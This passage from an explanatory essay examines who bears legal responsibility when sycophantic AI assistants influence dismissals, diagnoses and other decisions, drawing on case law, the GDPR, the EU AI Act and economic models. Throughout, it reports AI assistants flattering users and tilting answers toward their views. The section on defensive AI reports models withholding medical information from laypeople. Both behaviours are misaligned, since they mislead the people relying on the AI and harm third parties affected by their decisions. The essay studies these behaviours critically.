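- The supervisor intends it to lead to a dismissal or other adverse decision.
- It is a proximate cause of that decision, meaning that the link between them isn't too remote.

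The case arose under a statute that protects reservists, which the Court described as very similar to Title VII. Britain's Supreme Court reached a comparable result in *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), where a whistleblower's line manager had hidden the real reason for her dismissal from the colleague who decided to dismiss her.

American lawyers call this "cat's paw" liability, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire and then takes them. The monkey acts for its own gain, but a sycophantic assistant has no grudge against the employee, and any bias in its answer may have come from the manager's own prompt.

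Suppose a manager resents an employee's reserve duty, and an AI assistant agrees that the employee is unreliable. If the manager makes the decision, the employee doesn't need the cat's paw theory. The Supreme Court treated a hostile decision-maker as the obvious case of unlawful motive, and the assistant's agreement doesn't change the manager's motive.

The theory is useful when the manager sends the assistant's analysis to a human resources officer, who then dismisses the employee in good faith. The manager is in Mulally's position and the officer is in Buck's. The employer might argue that the assistant had reviewed the case independently, but the Court's reasoning gives that argument little support. The Court refused to treat an independent investigation as an automatic defence. If the investigation relies on facts from the biased supervisor, the employer has in effect delegated the fact-finding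 to that supervisor. A review by an assistant that knows only what the manager typed is a very clear example of this. The employer would escape liability if its investigation found grounds for dismissal unrelated to the manager's biased account.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but wanted a narrower rule. He would have protected an employer whose officer hears that information may be tainted, investigates reasonably and finds too little evidence to dispute the information. Under his rule the assistant's analysis could do more harm, because an officer has less reason to suspect bias when reading something that looks neutral.

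*Staub* fits badly when the bias comes from the model and no human shares it. The rule requires a supervisor with a hostile motive, and the Court left open whether an employer would be liable even for a biased co-worker. An employee could instead bring a disparate-impact claim, which does not require proof of motive but usually requires evidence of unequal outcomes across many decisions.

It doesn't fit the original dismissal example either. That manager was impatient and badly informed, but not hostile to a legally protected group. Flattery can make such a manager confident enough to dismiss someone unfairly without giving the employee a discrimination claim.

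### What ChatGPT told Krafton's chief executive

The Krafton case shows how a court can hold a company responsible without examining the chatbot's design. Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery described the chatbot's advice in unusual detail in her opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026). Fortis represented the former shareholders of Unknown Worlds, the studio Krafton had bought. The sale contract gave Ted Gill and the studio's two founders operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause.

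In spring 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that the studio's next game would trigger a payout of about $192 million. Changhan Kim, the chief executive, feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing the three for cause would probably not cancel the payout and could expose the company to a lawsuit and damage its reputation.

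Kim then turned to ChatGPT, which answered that the payout would be "difficult to cancel". He later deleted this chat, and the answer survives because he complained about it to Park on Slack. At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the payout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if there was no deal. ChatGPT produced a response strategy with a "pressure and leverage package", and the summary that Will quotes contained the following advice:

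- Present the dispute in public as a matter of quality and fans' trust, and counter the image of a large corporation against an independent studio.
- Take control of the publishing rights and of access to the game's code, by legal and technical means, and leave room to negotiate over a freeze on the payout.
- Prepare a legal defence by writing memos on the contract, logging all communications and seeking outside advice.
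- Offer key staff incentives to stay, and line up replacements in case people left.
- Combine hard and soft pressure, so that moderates inside the studio would push for a compromise.

Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the main online store for its games. It also posted a message on the studio's own websites, falsely telling fans that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game. Krafton dismissed all three executives on 1 July.

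In the court's account, ChatGPT's only discouraging advice was that the payout would be hard to cancel. The warning about a lawsuit came from Park. The quoted summary includes advice that Krafton prepare for a legal fight, but no warning that seizing control of the studio could itself breach the contract. It also includes no recommendation to dismiss anyone, and Kim had been considering dismissals before he consulted ChatGPT.

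On this evidence, ChatGPT didn't flatter Kim. It gave him an unwelcome answer that broadly matched Park's, then helped him pursue his goal anyway. But Kim wrote to Park that ChatGPT was "now" starting to give this answer, so its earlier replies may have been more encouraging, which nobody can check without the log.

Krafton was the only defendant. Will treated the chatbot's strategy as part of the evidence that Krafton wanted to avoid the payout, and found that the company's later justifications for the dismissals were pretexts. She did not need to decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether OpenAI owed the sellers anything. She reinstated Gill but not the founders, who had already stepped back from running the studio, and extended the deadline for earning the payout by 258 days.

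Gill left the studio again after the July settlement (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). All the studio's employees will receive bonuses in three annual instalments, according to PC Gamer's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out*.

Sidley warns companies that legal privilege may not cover an executive's prompts, so the other side may be able to obtain them as evidence. That helps an affected person who can afford to sue. But the sellers' strongest protection was the clause they had negotiated in the sale contract. Gill's separate employment agreement made him an at-will employee, and most American workers have no stronger protection than that.

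### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to this view is that people can be blamed for errors they had little means of seeing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks rather than shut the reactor down.

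Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and the crew had just over four minutes to work out what was wrong. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover fails, Elish argues, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned. Terms of use that make users responsible for checking every answer have a similar effect.

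Like those pilots, a flattered manager gets no warning, because an assistant that agrees for bad reasons looks the same as one that agrees for good reasons. The objection is even stronger for a doctor with a full waiting room, and there is evidence that doctors often miss AI errors.

Supporters of this view can reply that most decision-makers have far more control than the pilots did. The manager has days rather than minutes, and can telephone the employee without understanding anything about language models. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. She was also writing about public blame rather than legal liability.

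Making the organisation pay answers part of the objection. A hospital chooses the software, sets the workload and decides how much training doctors get, much as the managers at Three Mile Island decided when to repair the pipes. It can also try to recover money from the developer, although developers' standard contracts usually limit this.

But the individual can still fare worse than the organisation. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Uber settled with the victim's relatives, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

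### Does responsibility make people more careful?

Holding decision-makers responsible would be easier to defend if it improved their decisions. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with Chinese doctors. Of the 105 recruited, nine were excluded for failing attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups.

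Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctor could revise theirs and rate their confidence again before moving on to the next case. The groups differed in what the researchers told them about how doctors and AI developers divide responsibility.

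| Group | Division of responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | The doctor bears all of it | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | Doctor and developer share it equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | A reminder of responsibility appears when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no significant difference to either outcome compared with the control group. Doctors in the control group may have assumed they were responsible anyway. Equal responsibility made doctors' confidence a significantly worse guide to their accuracy. It may also have made them less accurate, but the drop of 9.6 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The dynamic group did significantly better than the control group on both outcomes. Its accuracy was 12.5 percentage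 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the differences arose after the doctors saw the AI's answer. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than doctors in the other two groups, but their results moved in opposite directions. This suggests that the reminders helped doctors judge when the AI was right. Liu and Wu think doctors in the equal group may have left some of the thinking to the AI, but they didn't measure how responsible the doctors felt.

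The results give mixed support to the view that decision-makers should be held responsible. Telling doctors that the developer shared the blame seems to have done harm, but telling them that they alone were responsible worked no better than telling them nothing. The groups were small, the cases were simulated and no doctor faced a real lawsuit, so the experiment can't show how actual liability would change behaviour. It also doesn't address who should compensate a patient after an error.

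The experiment also didn't test flattery. Its most successful method, which showed a reminder only when the doctor and the AI disagreed, would probably fail against flattery. A sycophantic assistant that knew the doctor's first guess would tend to agree with it, so the doctor with the anxiety diagnosis would move on to the next patient without seeing a reminder.

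## The view that affected people need rights of their own

Making the developer or the employer pay works only if somebody brings a claim. An employee who never learns about the assistant may still challenge the dismissal, but won't sue the developer. The developer may then pay too rarely to have a reason to remove the flattery.

Advocates for affected people therefore want the law to apply earlier. They usually ask for notice that a decision-maker used AI, the reasons for the decision, a chance to correct the information behind it, and human review. Americans already have similar protection against their government. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that agencies should preserve such protections when they automate decisions.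 Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a broader right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021).

These rights would suit the dismissal example because the employee knows the fact the manager left out. If the employee could see the reasons before the dismissal took effect, they could explain that they had been covering for a colleague.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The oldest American model is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed when companies were compiling files on people who had no right to see them. It covers "consumer reports", in which an agency passes on information about someone's credit, character, reputation or way of life for use in decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and tenancies. An employer who wants such a report has to follow several steps:

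- Before ordering the report, the employer tells the person in a separate document and gets their written permission.
- Before acting against the person because of the report, the employer gives them a copy and a summary of their rights.
- Afterwards, the employer names the agency and explains that the person can get a free copy and dispute what it contains.
- If the person disputes an item, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it can't verify.

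Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report must notify the applicant but doesn't have to send a copy of the report beforehand. People can dispute a report as incomplete as well as inaccurate, which matters when the problem is a missing fact. They can also sue, and for wilful violations the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 even if they can't prove how much they lost.

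In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI under the Act. Eightfold's hiring software is popular with large employers. The applicants allege that it secretly scored them and others from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026) and scraped data on more than a billion workers (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Under Fire*, 2026). Their complaint is that nobody gave them the disclosures the Act requires, so they don't have to prove that the scores were biased or wrong. Eightfold disputes the claims.

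Federal regulators once supported this reading of the Act. Guidance from 2024 applied it to hiring scores, but the government rescinded that guidance in 2025, according to *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work* (Rumage, 2026). The lawsuit has since moved from a California state court to a federal one. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information for an employer's internal use, according to *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (MLex, 2026). The case was still an unresolved test of the theory at the start of October, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026).

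A victory for the applicants would probably do little for an employee whose manager consulted a chat assistant. The applicants' case depends on treating Eightfold as an agency that gathers information about people and supplies reports on them. In the dismissal example, the manager supplied all the information, so Eightfold's defence would be even stronger for the assistant's developer than it is for Eightfold. An assistant that searched the web for a tenant's name and summarised the results would be closer to a reporting agency, though its developer could still argue that it isn't in the business of supplying reports on people.

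### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whether or not a reporting agency is involved. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

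The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having a member of staff approve whatever its software produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a poor score to a person known in the case as OQ, and a lender then refused OQ a loan. When OQ asked how the score worked, SCHUFA explained it only in outline and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

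The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose their protection, because SCHUFA would owe them no explanation and the lender wouldn't have the information to give one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in 2025, the Court added that a company can't satisfy the right to an explanation by handing over a complicated formula.

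An informal chat could meet part of this test, because the GDPR's definition of profiling covers automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. An assistant that calls an employee's missed deadlines a serious pattern is arguably making such an evaluation.

Showing that the manager drew strongly on the answer would be much harder. The lenders in *SCHUFA* received a score they hadn't produced and almost always followed it. The manager wanted to dismiss the employee before opening the assistant, and chose which facts to type in. Flattery helps the employer's defence, because the more closely an answer follows the manager's opinion, the easier it is to argue that the manager made the decision. An employee would have a better case if a human resources officer routinely fed managers' complaints into an assistant and did whatever it recommended.

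Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, the employee can ask the employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. That could include prompts and replies in a work account. The employee could also ask the employer to add anything missing from the record. But they would need a reason to ask, and they would get little if the manager had deleted the chat or used a personal account.

### What the EU AI Act requires

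The EU's AI Act puts duties on the organisation using a system as well as on its developer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, promotion and dismissal, school admissions and grading, and access to public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance. Ordinary private lettings are not on the list, which means many tenants would get nothing from these rules.

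A deploying organisation that uses a high-risk system from Annex III has to do the following:

- Tell people that it is using the system to make decisions about them, or to help make them. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.
- Give competent, trained staff the authority to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.
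- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.
- Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision, on request, to anyone whom the decision significantly and adversely affects.

Some organisations must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to identify who could be harmed, how, and what they would do about it. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A state school would normally have to do this assessment, but most private employers would not.

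Almost none of this helps anyone yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) concludes that the delay mostly bought the EU time. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. The transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 mainly protect people who talk to an AI or see its output, and the employee does neither.

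Even after 2027, a general assistant may not count as high-risk. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends largely on what its developer intends it for, as shown by its instructions and marketing. An organisation that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use takes on the developer's obligations (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). An employer that told its managers to use ChatGPT for dismissal decisions could therefore face heavy duties. It is much less clear what happens when one manager does this without telling anyone.

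### Colorado, California and Illinois

The United States has no federal equivalent, but several states have acted. Three of them have taken quite different approaches.

| State | Start date | When the rules apply | What the affected person gets | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | AI output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, correction of factual errors, and human review where "commercially reasonable" | The attorney general only |
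| California (privacy regulations) | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions | Software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Advance notice, a right to opt out with exceptions, and information about how the software reached its result | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | An employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline or discharge | Notice, and protection against discriminatory effects | The state human rights agency, and employees through its complaints process and the courts |

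Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, is the most detailed. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. It covers employment, housing, education and health care. However, hospitals and doctors' practices are largely exempt for decisions about patients and need only give a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Most schools can rely on their existing procedures for records and complaints.

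The act defines automated decision-making technology broadly enough to include a recommendation from a chat assistant, but it excludes tools that people use only to summarise or draft. It also excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its acceptable-use policy forbids such use. OpenAI's 2024 terms contained such a ban. A clause that makes users responsible could therefore also help take the assistant outside the act, although an employee could reply that the manager clearly intended to use it for such a decision.

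The employee would also have to show that the assistant "materially influenced" the dismissal. If the manager would have gone ahead anyway, the answer didn't affect the outcome. State officials invited comments on two competing tests for where to draw this line, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, and published a revised draft of the rules on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

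The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the 2024 law could still delay the new one, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date in both Colorado and California.

California's threshold is much higher. Its privacy regulations apply only when a business uses software's output without meaningful human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who reads an assistant's answer and then makes up their own mind would usually be outside the rules. SB 947, a bill awaiting the governor's signature when Mills described it, would ban employers from relying on AI alone to dismiss or discipline workers,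 which the manager in the example didn't do.

Illinois law comes closest to covering a manager's chat with an AI. It explicitly includes generative AI, and an employer that uses AI in a decision to discharge someone commits a civil rights violation if it doesn't notify them of that use. The statute has no exception for managers who make the final decision themselves. But it gives the employee no right to an explanation, a correction or a review, and an employer can't easily give notice of a chat it doesn't know about.

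### Why a flattering chat is a poor fit

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for software that scores or ranks people. They worried that busy officials would follow the software's mistakes, so they required a human with the power to disagree. When an AI flatters a manager, the mistake often starts with the manager, so requiring a human doesn't help if that person is the manager.

Some of the rights also don't cover the kind of error that flattery leaves in place. Colorado's act lets people correct false personal data, but the employee did miss three deadlines. The assistant's judgement that the pattern is serious is an opinion, and the act doesn't require anyone to correct opinions. An explanation would help more, since it would show the employee what the manager had left out. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial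 Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require specific reasons and would not accept a vague reference to internal policy.

Human review could help the most, provided that the reviewer hears from the employee. Colorado's act requires reviewers to consider relevant primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. It doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the original decision-maker, so on its wording alone a manager could review a dismissal they had decided on. It also doesn't stop a reviewer from putting the manager's account into another AI assistant.

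Lawmakers could close part of the gap by making the rights depend on how someone used an AI, rather than on what its developer sold it for, and by requiring an independent reviewer. They would then have to decide which uses count. If every spelling correction triggered a notice, nearly every dismissal letter would include one, and employees would learn nothing from it. If only requests for advice counted, employers would have to rely on managers to admit what they had asked, and some managers would switch to a personal account.

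### Do people use such rights?

Critics object that people ignore notices and that human review becomes a formality. New York City's experience supports the first objection. Since 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish bias audits and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so nobody can tell how many of the others broke it. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints about such tools.

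Even well-established rights go mostly unused. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2012 that fewer than one in five Americans obtained a copy of their credit file each year. In 2023 private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older Americans refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, and patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, according to the health research organisation KFF.

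In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that these policies can make flawed software look legitimate. A reviewer who only checks that a manager's decision sounds reasonable could likewise make the flattering chat behind it look legitimate.

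The best reply is that a right few people use can still prevent a lot of harm. In the same Medicare figures, insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that people appealed, or about 300,000 decisions. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so this doesn't mean that most of the other refusals were wrong. Similarly, in a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study of credit files, about one in five of the 1,001 participants found an error and got it corrected after a dispute.

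This reply is weaker for dismissals. A patient knows that an insurer refused a treatment and usually has a doctor to help. A dismissed employee may have no representative, and a successful review might return them to a manager who wanted them gone. There is no comparable evidence on appeals against decisions that a chat assistant influenced, because hardly anyone has had the right to appeal them.

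### Tenants and the SafeRent settlement

The best-known AI case about tenants shows what a single notice can achieve. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment. She had a reference covering 17 years of rent payments. The management company rejected her because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, and told her it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result.

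Louis had no right to a review that could have saved the tenancy, but she knew that a score had decided her application. She became a lead plaintiff in a class action alleging that SafeRent's scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants who used vouchers, partly because the scores gave too little weight to the vouchers. In November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the scores.

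The SafeRent case concerned scoring rather than flattery, and because SafeRent scored many applicants, lawyers could look for a pattern across them. A tenant whose landlord asked ChatGPT whether to refuse a renewal would have no score to dispute and no group of similar tenants to join. The Fair Credit Reporting Act probably wouldn't require the landlord to mention the chat.

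## The view that no special rule is needed

Sceptics doubt that flattery by an AI does enough extra harm to justify the cost of notices, independent reviewers and multiplied damages. They argue that people discount flattery when they expect it, that human advisers flatter too, and that new liability could make assistants less useful. They add that the law already covers an unfair dismissal or a missed diagnosis, whatever advice came before it.

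### Discounting expected flattery

House buyers know that estate agents praise every property, so they mostly ignore the praise. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, apply similar reasoning to AI in a short mathematical model. They use it to explain why, in their experiment, a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together on average.

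In the model, two users with opposite opinions want to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI has evidence of its own, s, which is correct apart from random error. It shifts its message toward each user's leaning, so the user receives

m = s + βd

Here β is the strength of the flattery, and d is +1 for one user and −1 for the other. A rational user who expects flattery of strength β̄ subtracts that amount, then takes a weighted average of what remains and her own opinion. If the advice gets weight w and the users started Δμ apart, the gap between them changes by

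w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

When the flattery is as strong as the users expect, the first term is zero and the gap shrinks by wΔμ, as it would if both users knew the adviser was honest.

Suppose two managers consider the same employee and score the case for dismissal on a scale where positive numbers favour it. One starts at 4 and the other at −4. The AI's evidence supports a score of 1, and both managers give its advice half the weight.

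| Situation | Actual flattery | Flattery the managers expect | Final scores | Gap (8 before the advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers expect the right amount | 2 | 2 | 2.5 and −1.5 | 4 |
| Naive managers | 2 | 0 | 3.5 and −2.5 | 6 |
| More flattery than they expect | 5 | 2 | 4 and −3 | 7 |
| Far more than they expect | 7 | 2 | 5 and −4 | 9 |

Advice pushes the managers further apart only if the unexpected part of the flattery exceeds half the original gap. But smaller errors can still get someone dismissed. If the AI's evidence had pointed to −5, the first manager would have allowed for flattery of 2, ended at −0.5 and kept the employee. Without that allowance, the same manager would have ended at 0.5 and dismissed them.

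Discounting also corrects for flattery only on average. An employee whose manager receives an unusually flattering answer is not helped when another manager receives an unusually blunt one. If the flattery varies a lot in strength, rational users give all the advice less weight, including the useful part.

The model also fits the dismissal example badly because the AI in the model has independent evidence, while the assistant in the example had only what the manager had typed. Even a manager who ignored every compliment in the assistant's reply wouldn't learn from it that the employee had been covering for a colleague.

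Users may also find it hard to tell how much to discount a chatbot's answers for flattery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who knows that a chatbot may flatter her but not how often. During the conversation, she tries to work out both how often it flatters her and whether a claim is true. The researchers counted how often she became at least 99% sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds.

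This happened much less often than with a naive user, but when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies, it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the flattery became obvious and she stopped trusting the replies. A chatbot that could only select among true facts misled her more often than one that could make things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. In Konigsberg's related simulations, wary users passed on nearly as much distortion as naive ones, which is a further reason to doubt that awareness protects third parties.

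These results don't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann. People can discount correctly on average while a few become confidently wrong, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases they found were small.

### Human yes-men

Managers received bad advice before chatbots existed. An employee could lose a job because a deputy agreed with the boss, and few people would propose a special law to prevent that. Sceptics of a special rule for AI say its advice should be compared with the advice a manager would otherwise get, which may be no better.

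Economists have a standard explanation for why subordinates agree with their bosses. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considers firms that evaluate workers subjectively because they have no objective measure of the work. Suppose a boss asks an analyst to estimate a product's sales and will never learn the true figure. The boss can only compare the analyst's estimate with their own rough one, and pay more when the two are close. This rewards effort, since careful work usually brings the analyst closer to the truth and therefore to the boss's estimate. But it also rewards guessing what the boss thinks. If the analyst's research suggests 60 and the boss seems to believe 80, reporting 70 pays better than reporting 60.

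The boss then learns less from the analyst's work. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. Preference training has a similar weakness, because a rater who can't check an answer may judge it by whether it matches their own opinion.

Other economists questioned whether the problem is unavoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make a worker both try hard and report truthfully. If so, having yes-men is partly the employer's choice, and flattery from an AI may likewise be partly the choice of a developer that trains it on raters' approval.

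In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. The donation result supports the sceptics, although deciding how much to donate is very different from deciding whether to dismiss someone.

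A human deputy can also know things the manager left out. In the dismissal example, a deputy might have remembered who was on leave. At Krafton, a colleague, not ChatGPT, warned that dismissals could lead to a lawsuit. The comparison therefore supports the sceptics' view only when the manager would otherwise have asked a yes-man or nobody.

### Over-cautious and contrarian assistants

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or avoid risky patients mainly to reduce the chance of a lawsuit. Sceptics fear that developers would react similarly to liability. A developer could withdraw advice about staff, or train its assistant to object by default.

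An assistant that always objects is no more informative than one that always agrees. In the earlier invented example, five of every 100 dismissals were wrongful, so an assistant that opposed all 100 would be wrong 95 times. Managers would soon ignore it, but before then it might persuade one of them to keep an employee who was harassing colleagues.

Gringras's *Defensive AI* mostly makes a different argument, though its title suggests support for this one. Gringras claims that developers have trained their models to withhold correct medical statements to avoid liability for wrong ones. In Gringras's study, six leading models withheld important information from laypeople that they gave to people who seemed to be doctors. The article opens with a patient who tells a chatbot about headaches, failing peripheral vision and weight loss. The chatbot mentions eye strain, but when a doctor reports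 the same symptoms, it mentions a possible pituitary tumour and the need for an urgent scan.

Gringras argues that developers are already exposed to claims for what their models leave out, under an American rule that someone who volunteers to help must do so with reasonable care. A falsely reassured patient may be less likely to see a doctor than one who received no answer. Gringras recommends that models give everyone the full information with suitable context, as they already do for doctors. The article doesn't conclude that developers should face less liability.

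The article only partly supports the sceptics. It describes how fear of one kind of lawsuit could make a model less useful, but it infers the companies' motive from their models' behaviour, and developers may have wanted to avoid frightening people. The patients in the article are also users of the chatbot, not third parties. If courts held developers responsible for omissions as well as errors, refusing to discuss a difficult subject would no longer be the safe choice. For a manager's assistant, a harmful omission could be failing to ask for the employee's explanation.

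### Relying on existing law

Courts have already penalized people who relied on bad AI output. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) mentions American lawyers fined $1,000 to $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. Existing law may also apply to developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product and allowed claims about its design to proceed.

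Sceptics can also appeal to equal treatment. If one manager consults an AI and another consults a friend, and each dismisses an employee after hearing an equally one-sided account, both employees suffer the same loss for the same reason. It is hard to justify a right that only the employee whose manager used the AI would have. Sceptics can accept that American at-will workers and students have little protection, but argue that lawmakers should improve it for all of them. A general right to be heard before dismissal would help both employees, and nobody would have to prove what a manager had typed into a chatbot.

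This argument is strong on compensation but weaker on prevention. Unlike a friend who gives one manager bad advice, a widely used model can show the same bias in thousands of conversations. A claim against one employer gives the developer little reason to change the model, so sceptics of a special rule have to rely on customers to demand a better model.

### Whether competition would reduce flattery

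*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001) argues that the market already punishes human flattery, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Recent evidence on AI is mildly encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend toward more sycophancy across 102 models, and some newer models resist pressure from users better than older ones.

However, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that flattery can be profitable even if nobody rewards agreement. In its model, a company advertises its AI's reliability, perhaps with scores on mathematics problems. A user asks about another subject and doesn't know whether the AI is equally reliable there. The company wants the AI to look as good as advertised.

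A reliable AI can give answers far from the user's prior opinion because it gives more weight to its evidence than to that opinion. With the reliability levels in the paper's numerical example, if the evidence points 10 units away from the user's opinion, an AI as good as advertised would move its answer 9.7 units, while an honest answer from the weaker AI would move only 3. If users check a quarter of all answers regardless of content, the company does best by exaggerating the weaker AI's answers by about 19%.

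Users may instead check mainly the answers that surprise them. A check tends to expose the weaker AI. The company therefore benefits from answers that attract few checks, which are the ones close to the user's opinion. In the same example, Cheng and Reshidi let the chance of a check rise from zero for an unsurprising answer toward a quarter for a very surprising one. The company's best policy then makes the AI sycophantic in about 85% of cases.

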